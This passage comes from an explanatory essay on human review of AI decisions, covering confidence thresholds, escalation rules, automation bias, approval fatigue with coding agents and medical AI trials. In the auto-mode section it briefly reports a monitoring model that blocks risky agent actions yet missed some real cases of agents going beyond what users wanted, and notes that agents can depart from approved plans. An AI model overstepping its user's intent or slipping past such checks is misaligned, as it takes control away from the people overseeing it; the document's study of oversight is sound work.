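At a threshold of 0.70, the system keeps 269 cases and gets 265 of them (98.5%) right. It sends the other 277 to reviewers, and its answers to 67 of those are wrong. If a review costs a twentieth as much as an error and the reviewer is always right, reviewing a group is worthwhile when the system gets more than 5% of its cases wrong. Only the bottom two groups meet that condition, so a threshold of 0.70 is right. If a review costs a fiftieth as much as an error, the 0.70 to 0.80 group is worth reviewing too, at about 40 reviews for each error found.

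The number of errors left after review depends mostly on the reviewers. If they catch 90% of the 67 errors sent to them, about 11 remain, including the four the system kept. If they catch half, about 38 remain. The cases sent to them would not be easy to judge. The agent was right on 76% of them. Bao and colleagues report that four physicians in an earlier study correctly diagnosed 78% of a sample from largely the same set of patients, and that sample included easy cases. A doctor working only from the same records might therefore do no better than the agent, but one who could examine the patient or order another test might do much better.

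MIRA-v2 works through each case five times and measures its confidence by how far the five diagnoses agree. In the 269 cases each system was most confident about, MIRA-v2 made nine errors with GPT-OSS-120B, five with GLM-5 and three with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with four for Decision2Care. When each system kept the 70% of cases it was most confident about, the Claude version made seven errors and Decision2Care made 19. A hospital that could run a slow agent five times per patient might therefore pass far fewer cases to doctors by using MIRA-v2, the free-text agent. Decision2Care needs only one fast run, and its log is easier to check.

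### What breaks a threshold

The break-even rule requires the true probability of an error, and a confidence score may not provide it. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, answers that score 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Decision2Care's confidence averaged 0.65, but it was right 86.5% of the time, and its answers that scored between 0.70 and 0.80 were right 97.5% of the time. A hospital with a break-even point of 5% that took the scores literally would set the threshold at 0.95 and review at least 398 cases instead of 277.

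A team can avoid this mistake by grouping past cases by score and measuring the error rate in each group, as in the table above. This works even with a badly calibrated score, as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. If someone picks one correct and one incorrect Decision2Care diagnosis at random, the correct one has the higher score about 83% of the time. Bao and colleagues tested only this kind of ranking. They say a hospital would have to assess calibration, and set and validate the threshold, on its own patients.

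Error rates measured on one group of patients may not hold for another. Of the 269 cases that Decision2Care kept, 130 were appendicitis, and it got all of those right. Without the appendicitis patients, the same threshold would keep only 35% of cases, and the error rate on kept cases would nearly double, from 1.5% to 2.9%. The system kept one of the 21 pneumonia cases and none of the 13 heart failure cases, so a hospital that sees more older patients with chest complaints would benefit much less from it. Every patient in the study also had one of the 12 chosen diseases, and a real emergency department can't assume that.

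A change in the available evidence can also affect how well a confidence threshold works. When Bao and colleagues withheld the patients' histories, accuracy over all cases fell to 59.4%. Confidence fell too, so the system kept only 35.1% of cases, and it still got 97.5% of those right. They then replaced the results that had confirmed each disease with normal ones, and accuracy over all cases fell to 22.2%. The system kept only 4.2% of cases but got about one in six of those wrong, a far higher error rate than before. The threshold limited the number of errors only because the system escalated nearly every case.

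A threshold also can't catch a wrong answer that has a high score. In each of the four errors that Decision2Care kept, the diagnosis came from a single imaging report, which raised the agent's confidence from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. In one case, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder), and the agent adopted that as its diagnosis. The recorded diagnosis was pancreatitis, and the agent had never ordered the enzyme test that points to it. Another of the four is arguable, because the agent named the bleeding that followed an operation, while the record listed the disease that had led to the operation. To avoid keeping any errors, the system would have had to keep only its 69 most confident cases.

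A different check could test for this weakness. Because the diagnosis takes seconds, code could repeat it without the most influential imaging report and escalate the case if the answer changed. When Bao and colleagues removed that report, three of the four confident errors became correct diagnoses. But many correct diagnoses also depend on a scan. Removing all CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 percentage points among the 303 patients who had one, so at least 74 correct diagnoses became wrong. This check could therefore send many correct diagnoses to reviewers.

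### Rules about the state of the record

Code can also decide what to escalate by looking for problems in the information the model received. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with confidence scores. They wrote 40 healthcare scenarios, each in five versions, with two wordings per version, making 400 test cases. One version was complete and clear. The other four had a missing fact, an outdated summary, conflicting evidence, or a warning sign that arrived after the request. The model could answer, ask for clarification, decline, or escalate.

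When a patient requests more thyroid medicine, the right action depends on what the record and messages contain. The model should answer if the record is complete and ask if the dose is missing. It should escalate to a person if a late message mentions palpitations, tremor and weight loss, which suggest too much thyroid hormone.

Zheng and colleagues tested five small open-weight models, with up to 9.7 billion parameters. The models failed to escalate between 32% and 97% of the cases they should have, even with a prompt that listed problems such as conflicts, missing facts and out-of-date summaries, and warned that missing an escalation was worse than escalating unnecessarily. The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose an acceptable action in 97% of clear cases, but in only 78% of cases with a conflict and 69% with a missing fact. Out-of-date summaries caused it little trouble.

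Models often identified the danger but did not act on it. In the thyroid case, Gemma-3-4B named the symptoms but still asked for clarification. The prompt also made Gemma worse at escalating by shifting it towards asking questions.

The models' stated confidence was little help in choosing which cases to send to a person. Each model's average was between 0.83 and 0.95, and confidence barely differed between right and wrong decisions. When the researchers tuned a threshold on confidence alone, the best setting they found left every model's decisions unchanged.

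They then added a controller that searched the text for signs of conflict, missing information and high-risk symptoms. It combined these signs with the stated confidence into a risk score and escalated cases above a threshold. Missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%. The controller did at least as well when it used only the signs in the text and ignored the confidence score.

The controller also escalated between 7% and 17% of the cases that didn't need it. With Qwen3.5-9B, it caught eight more of the 100 necessary escalations and made 12 more unnecessary ones. That is a good trade if a missed escalation is five times as bad as an unnecessary one, the ratio the researchers chose in advance, but not if the two are equally bad.

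The rules were also fragile. The controller recognised all 30 example phrases the researchers wrote, ten for each of the three signs, but none of them after they were reworded. It recognised "shortness of breath" but not "dyspnea", the medical term for it. It also wrongly detected a numb arm in "pharmacy, lot number", which contains the letters "arm" and "numb". The people who wrote the rules knew the test scenarios, which probably made the results look better, and one author, who was not a clinician, decided which action was right in each case. The study included no leading model, and the benefit was already small for the largest model tested. It disappeared among cases with only one acceptable action.

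The general approach should work better when it depends on which data the record contains instead of how the record is worded. In the insurance example, code could escalate a request if the record contains a referral to another clinic but no letter back from it. That rule would catch the missing physiotherapy letter however confident the model was, as long as the clinic stores referrals in a form that code can search.

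### Whether help would change the answer

Both approaches look for cases that the model may get wrong, but a review helps only if the reviewer can correct the mistake. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) starts from the value of help, defined as the probability that help would improve the agent's answer. In the break-even rule, this probability is e × c, the chance that the model is wrong multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate. If no reviewer could settle a case, sending it to one achieves nothing, even when the model is very unsure.

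The *missed-support error* is the share of cases the agent handled alone among those where help would have improved the answer. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for any limit on this error, the policy that requests help least often is to request it when the value of help exceeds a threshold.

One study tested three models on diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and maths. Depending on the task, help meant further patient details, a database query, facts about the house, or advice from a stronger model. When the models decided whether to request help, they failed to do so in between 11% and 71% of the cases where it would have been useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash requested help on 65% of the maths problems, although help would have improved only 4% of the answers, and it still failed to ask in 14% of the cases where help would have improved the answer.

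Their alternative puts the choice in code outside the model. The code estimates how useful help would be in each case and always requests it above a threshold. Below the threshold, it still requests help at random, for instance in one case in ten. If a random request proves useful, the code lowers the threshold a lot, because that request represents about ten similar cases, most of which received no help. If a request above the threshold proves useful, the code raises the threshold slightly. The two adjustments balance when the missed-support error reaches the target.

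The researchers set each target to the error rate the model had reached on its own. With value estimates learned from the text of earlier cases, the code matched that rate in all 12 combinations of model and task, with fewer requests than the model had made by itself. When it used the model's stated confidence instead, it sometimes needed more. However, the targets were as high as 71%, so the experiments mostly show how to get the same results with less help and leave open how much help a strict target would require.

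Kiyani and colleagues also prove that the error stays close to the target for any sequence of cases, but the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With random requests in one case in ten and a step size of 0.05, which they used in many of their tests, the 95% guarantee allows the error to exceed the target by 69 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help was useful. After 100,000 such cases, it allows six points. In the experiments, the error settled near the target much sooner. The method also counts every missed case equally, however much harm it does, and it requires feedback after each request on whether the help improved the answer. A shop gets this feedback when the clerk overrules the model, but a hospital may have to wait weeks for it.

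A team can use the random requests without the rest of the method, and should have some reason to, because otherwise nobody would examine the cases the system keeps. But confident errors are so rare that a small sample will often miss them. If doctors had reviewed a random tenth of the 269 cases that Decision2Care kept, they would have had about a 66% chance of seeing none of its four errors. At that error rate, the system would have to keep about 2,000 cases for a one-in-ten sample to have a 95% chance of including an error.

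## What a human reviewer catches and misses

Sending a case to a person makes a system safer only if that person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also overturns 2% of the 950 correct ones. If the reviewer replaces every wrong recommendation they catch with a right one, they fix 30 errors and add 19. That leaves 39 errors, only 22% fewer than the model made alone.

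If the model improves and the reviewer stays the same, review can add more errors than it removes:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct recommendations overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 32 | 19 | 13 | 19 | 32 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 24 |

If the model is wrong with probability e, and the reviewer catches a share c of the errors and overturns a share w of the correct recommendations, review reduces the number of errors only when

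c × e > w × (1 − e)

This reviewer breaks even at an error rate of about 3.2%. Review can still be worthwhile below that rate if a missed error does more harm than a wrongly overturned recommendation. In the last row, the reviewer prevents six errors and creates 20, which is worthwhile if each of the six would have done ten times as much harm as each of the 20.

The catch rate will probably fall below 60% as errors become rarer, though. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people look for tools among pictures of other objects, a task a little like screening baggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

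### Automation bias in earlier experiments

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research.

In 2014, four human-factors researchers pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, using the stages and levels described earlier. While the automation worked, performance tended to be better with more automation. The average rank correlation was 0.51, where 1 would mean that each increase in automation came with an improvement. When the automation failed and people had to take over, performance tended to be worse with more automation, with an average correlation of −0.34. In the six experiments that moved from automating the analysis to automating the choice of action, the correlations were 0.68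 when the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed, although the second figure seems to come from only two of the six. The researchers advised keeping people involved in choosing an action if a failure would be serious.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. Most of the 18 experiments used students. A breakdown is also easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer, so the results are better evidence about losing practice than about failing to spot errors.

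More recent experiments test people's ability to judge an AI system's advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own by 0.23.

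The effect of adding a person depended on who was better at the task. When people were better alone, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for several tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both in identifying birds and in detecting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, but detected fake reviews with only 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. The difference probably arises because people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the AI's advice.

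Models have improved much since 2023, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel reviews. This fits a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, reported by Medical Economics, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. But these comparisons mostly measure average performance, and a reviewer who lowers the average could still be worth having if they stop the few most damaging mistakes.

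### Clinicians given wrong advice

Researchers can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some in the advice they receive. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

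| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate, and even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. If those rates hold for the last 40 mammograms, inexperienced readers got about 62% of them right and very experienced readers about 71%. The suggestions themselves were right 70% of the time, so a reader who copied every one would have done about as well as the very experienced group. The study was a simulation, and a 30% error rate would be high for a real product.

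*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a later trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

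The physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those who received advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, and their first choice was right in 76.1% of cases. The second group saw errors in only three of its six cases. If it did as well as the first group on the other three, its physicians got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with bad advice.

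The trial had no group that worked without AI, so some of that fall may have come from losing good advice. The physicians might have missed some of those diagnoses by themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation that measured the unaided accuracy of 223 health professionals. Wrong advice misled them, lowering their accuracy significantly below that level.

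A randomised trial in cardiology, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had more favourable results. General cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They identified most of the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE's help. The hallucinations were the model's own mistakes, and many were mild, such as mentioning a feature that was not in the scan report. The cardiologists could check a claim like that against the report, but to spot a wrong diagnosis they would have to work out the right one. They reported the hallucinations themselves, so the 6.5% may leave out errors that none of them recognised.

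### Approval fatigue

The doctors in these trials reviewed a few dozen cases at most, while people who use coding agents may review hundreds of actions a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. People often stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. It reports that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

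Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

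The early figure suggests that most people weren't reading the requests carefully even before they had seen many. With a catch rate of 13.6%, 84.1% of runs would be clean in the earlier system of 20 model decisions, barely more than the 81.8% with no checks.

Anthropic tested the same commands on "auto mode", in which a second model examines each risky action and can block it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, but would have caught about 16 if the two checks had failed independently. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode became the default for most individual users and small teams later that month.

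Anthropic ran this study on its own product, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. The post also does not report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands during the study. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Even so, replacing the human reviewer here adds a model decision to every risky action and probably makes the system safer.

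Many users have stopped reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they supervise by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may also come too late to prevent damage.

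### What helps reviewers

One remedy is to ask for the person's own judgement before showing the machine's. Someone who has already written down an answer will notice if the machine gives a different one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs in an experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or request it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least.

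Whether reviewers judge a case before or after seeing the AI's answer may matter less for experts who receive mostly good advice. In a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial included no planted errors, so it provides little evidence of how well clinicians catch them. Making a full judgement first takes a reviewer about as long as doing the job without AI. A clinic could require this only for the most serious decisions, or ask the reviewer for a single fact instead, such as how many weeks of physiotherapy the patient has had.

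Another remedy is to show the reviewer evidence instead of a verdict. Adding an explanation to the verdict seems to help much less. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation is an argument for the model's answer, and a fluent model can produce a persuasive one even when the answer is wrong.

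Holstein and Aleven's *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* describes Lumilo, smart glasses for teachers whose pupils use tutoring software in class. If the software diagnoses a pupil as struggling with a skill, the teacher can see the diagnosis together with examples of the pupil's recent mistakes. Teachers often used the examples to second-guess the diagnosis. They also combined the alerts with what they knew about the pupil. When Lumilo flagged one pupil as possibly off task, the teacher thought this was out of character, asked how the pupil was feeling, and learned about a recent break-up.

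These classroom observations don't show how many wrong diagnoses the examples helped teachers catch. More information can also overwhelm people. Holstein and Aleven cite an experiment in which showing people more of how a model worked made them worse at noticing its errors. In the insurance example, a dated list of physiotherapy sessions would probably help a clinician more than the model's full reasoning.

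A reviewer can also be warned about doubtful recommendations. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians who had AI training. All of them saw ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, three with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light and score for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The physicians may also have been following the other models instead of examining the case more closely, in which case the light would mislead them whenever all the models made the same mistake.

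Teams can also ask for fewer, more consequential approvals. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because the user can compare it with what they wanted. Many of the rejections are probably about taste or a misunderstood request, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous plans. An agent can also depart from a plan after someone has approved it, so code still has to check the actions that matter most.

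Irreversible actions may be rare. When Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a team that required approval only for irreversible actions would review roughly eight in every thousand. As with other checks, code should decide which actions need approval, not the model.

Reviewers also need enough time. A clerk who must review 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently, so quick access to the original records probably matters as much as time. But time alone isn't enough. The physicians in the 2025 trial averaged 12.5 minutes per case and could consult other resources, yet the planted errors still misled many of them.

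There is less evidence on authority to refuse, but the incentives are clear. If approving a recommendation takes one click and refusing it requires a written justification, a busy reviewer will tend to approve. Auto mode avoids this problem because blocking a command causes little disruption. The agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue. A company can make refusal easier for people too, for instance by not counting refused cases against a clerk's targets.

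But encouraging people to refuse also leads them to overturn more correct recommendations. Medical Economics notes that highly trained experts are especially likely to override good advice from an algorithm. Suppose the reviewer at the start of this section becomes more sceptical and catches 80% of the wrong recommendations but overturns 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer now misses ten errors and creates about 48. The total of 58 is higher than it would be with no review.

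### When nobody can act in time

None of these remedies works if the decision can't wait for a person. A shop can hold a payment until a clerk is free, but two aircraft on a collision course can't stop, and keeping the same course is also a decision.

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, issues an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft coordinate automatically, so if one crew is told to climb, the other is told to descend. Pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds, which leaves no time to work out whether the instruction is right.

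On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were flying towards the same point at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller at Skyguide, the Swiss company responsible for that airspace, was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone line and part of his conflict warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the conflict, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The cargo crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions began, killing all 71 people on board.

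If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the planes would have missed each other. They probably would have missed even if both crews had ignored it, because the cargo plane would have stayed level while the other passed below. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. In their 2004 report, the German investigators found that the rules for such a conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now state clearly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

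Here the safer design took a decision away from a person and gave it to a machine. But TCAS is conventional code that makes one narrow kind of decision, and engineers can test it on huge numbers of simulated encounters before anyone relies on it. People still review its behavior, but they do so in advance, when they set and test the rules. A team can handle other fast decisions the same way, by fixing in advance what the system may do without asking. If the system can safely wait, code can also make waiting the default, so that no payment goes out until someone has reviewed it.

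The same applies to systems that act unless a person objects within a set time, which is level 6 on the scale described earlier. If the reviewer can't understand the case within that time, the system is deciding on its own.

### Who takes the blame

Critics of human review argue that a reviewer who can't realistically catch errors is there mainly to take the blame for them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also faulted Uber for doing too little to guard against the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation.

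*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) explains how American law can encourage this arrangement. When a product injures somebody, its maker can argue that human error contributed to the harm, which may reduce or even eliminate what it has to pay. Adding a person to supervise an AI system gives the maker more chances to argue this. Companies can also use contracts to shift liability to the businesses and consumers who use their systems. The supervisor may then be responsible for a system they don't understand and can't inspect. In the worst case, Tschider argues, the human in the loop protects the company so well that nobody properly examines whether its product is safe.

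The reply is that this objection applies to nominal review, and some reviewers do catch errors. The cardiologists found most of AMIE's hallucinations, and people who were better than the AI at identifying birds improved on its answers by a wide margin. A named person can also hear an objection and change a decision, which is one reason some laws require human oversight. It is fair to hold a reviewer partly responsible if they had the evidence, the time and the power to refuse.

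Courts can also hold the people who designed the job responsible. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide managers of manslaughter over the Überlingen collision. Tschider proposes changing the law to move liability from people in the loop to those outside it, who design, test and govern the system. A company could then no longer protect itself by adding a reviewer who had little chance of catching errors. It would also have a reason to measure how many errors its reviewers miss, which it can do by planting known errors (covered in a later section).

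## Diagnosis, screening and prescribing

Medicine has unusually detailed evidence about which decisions an AI system can safely make, because researchers test some medical AI systems in trials and independent doctors grade the results. The five systems in this table differ in what the AI decides and who reviews the case afterwards.

| System | What the AI decides | Who examines the case afterwards |
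|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | Whether to alert a clinician to a likely error | The clinician, if there is an alert |
| MASAI trial, Sweden | Whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram | At least one radiologist, every time |
| ChestLink, Europe | Whether a chest X-ray is normal | Nobody, if the AI reports it as normal |
| LumineticsCore, United States | Whether a patient with diabetes needs an eye specialist | An eye specialist, if the AI refers the patient |
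| Doctronic, Utah | Whether to renew a prescription | A physician every time at first, and later only in escalated cases |

### A background check on clinicians

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three attempts by Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, to catch its clinicians' mistakes. The first, in 2019 and 2020, used coded decision trees for some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, although Penda was also improving quality in other ways. But the decision trees couldn't cover the variety of patients who came in. In 2024 Penda added an LLM that clinicians could consult by pressing a button, but they used it in only about 60% of visits.

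The third version, AI Consult, runs in every visit, so nobody has to remember to ask for it. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green shows only a tick, and yellow shows a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge, but they can still leave their plan unchanged.

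In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covers 106 clinicians and nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 outside physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Errors were still common. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%.

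A green tick is also a model decision, and nobody checks it. Graders still found errors in 20.5% of diagnoses and 33.6% of treatments for which the model's last answer was green. Error rates were higher when clinicians left the answer in red, at 46.2% for diagnoses and 68.1% for treatments. The graders often disagreed about what counted as an error, so some of the errors behind green ticks may be matters of opinion.

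Clinicians paid little attention to the warnings at first. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could compare the two groups. Early in the first month, both groups finished 35–40% of visits with a red warning unresolved. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others. Treatment errors in the first month were only 4.3% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

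One death in each group shows what can happen when nobody sees or acts on a warning. In the group without access, a young adult with chest pain died after the software recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs, advice that was hidden from the clinician. In the group with access, an infant with low oxygen died during the first month, when warnings were not yet reliably visible. The software issued several red alerts, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

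OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The graders saw only written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The typical visit took about three minutes longer with the tool. Eight days later, 3.8% of the tool group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could again be due to chance.

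### One reader or two

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The AI chose whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and this was an autonomous decision because nobody reviewed it. If the AI gave a low score to a mammogram that showed a cancer, only the second reading was lost, and one radiologist could still find the cancer.

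Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results for nearly 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer with AI, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers narrowly met their goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. They did not show a reduction, although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "Fewer missed cancer cases".

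Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers eventually diagnosed, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Lund University also reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the women who had them. The trial also can't show how much of the extra detection came from the marks on the images and how much from the choice of one reader or two.

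### Images that no clinician reads

Some systems go further and leave out the human reader. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist, recommends another test in a year, or asks for new photographs if the first ones are too poor to judge.

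Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and his colleagues tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites before the FDA authorised it. They compared its results with those of an independent centre that had more detailed images. The system detected 87% of patients whose disease was serious enough to refer and correctly cleared 91% of the others. It would have sent home about 13% of the patients who needed a specialist, with advice to return in a year.

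ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It reports a chest X-ray as normal only when its confidence is very high, and leaves every other image to a radiologist. In a study published in 2023, Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark ran it on 1,529 past X-rays and compared its results with the judgement of specialist radiologists. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images. The hospitals' original reports mentioned an abnormality in 72.3% of them, although radiologists often leave out old or trivial findings. For critical findings, which radiologists would rarely leave out, ChestLink flagged 99.8% and the reports mentioned 93.5%.

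Despite the 99.1% figure, ChestLink's kept error rate was nearly 8%. It would have reported only about 130 of the X-rays by itself, and ten of those were abnormal. Only one of the ten had a critical finding. The rate was high partly because 72% of the patients in the sample had an abnormal X-ray. In a clinic where most people are healthy, a much smaller share of the X-rays ChestLink reports as normal would be abnormal.

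LumineticsCore and AI Consult are a problem for any version of the principle that only counts autonomous decisions. LumineticsCore makes one decision per patient, and nobody checks the result if it finds nothing. AI Consult gives about seven or eight answers per visit and leaves every clinical decision to a person. But researchers can measure LumineticsCore's mistakes against an accepted standard, there is usually another chance to catch a missed case a year later, and the software can only refer or clear the patient. AI Consult's misses can involve any disease, and the experts who graded the visits couldn't agree on which ones contained errors. The two error rates don't show which system is better, because the eye test is a much easier task, but they do show that a team can know far more about the safety of one narrow decision than of many broad ones.

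Having primary care doctors review the eye test's results might achieve little, since few are trained to read the photographs. A clinic that waited for a specialist's approval instead would lose much of the benefit of testing patients on the spot.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

American law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In January 2026 Utah waived its rules for Doctronic, a company whose AI chatbot renews prescriptions online. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

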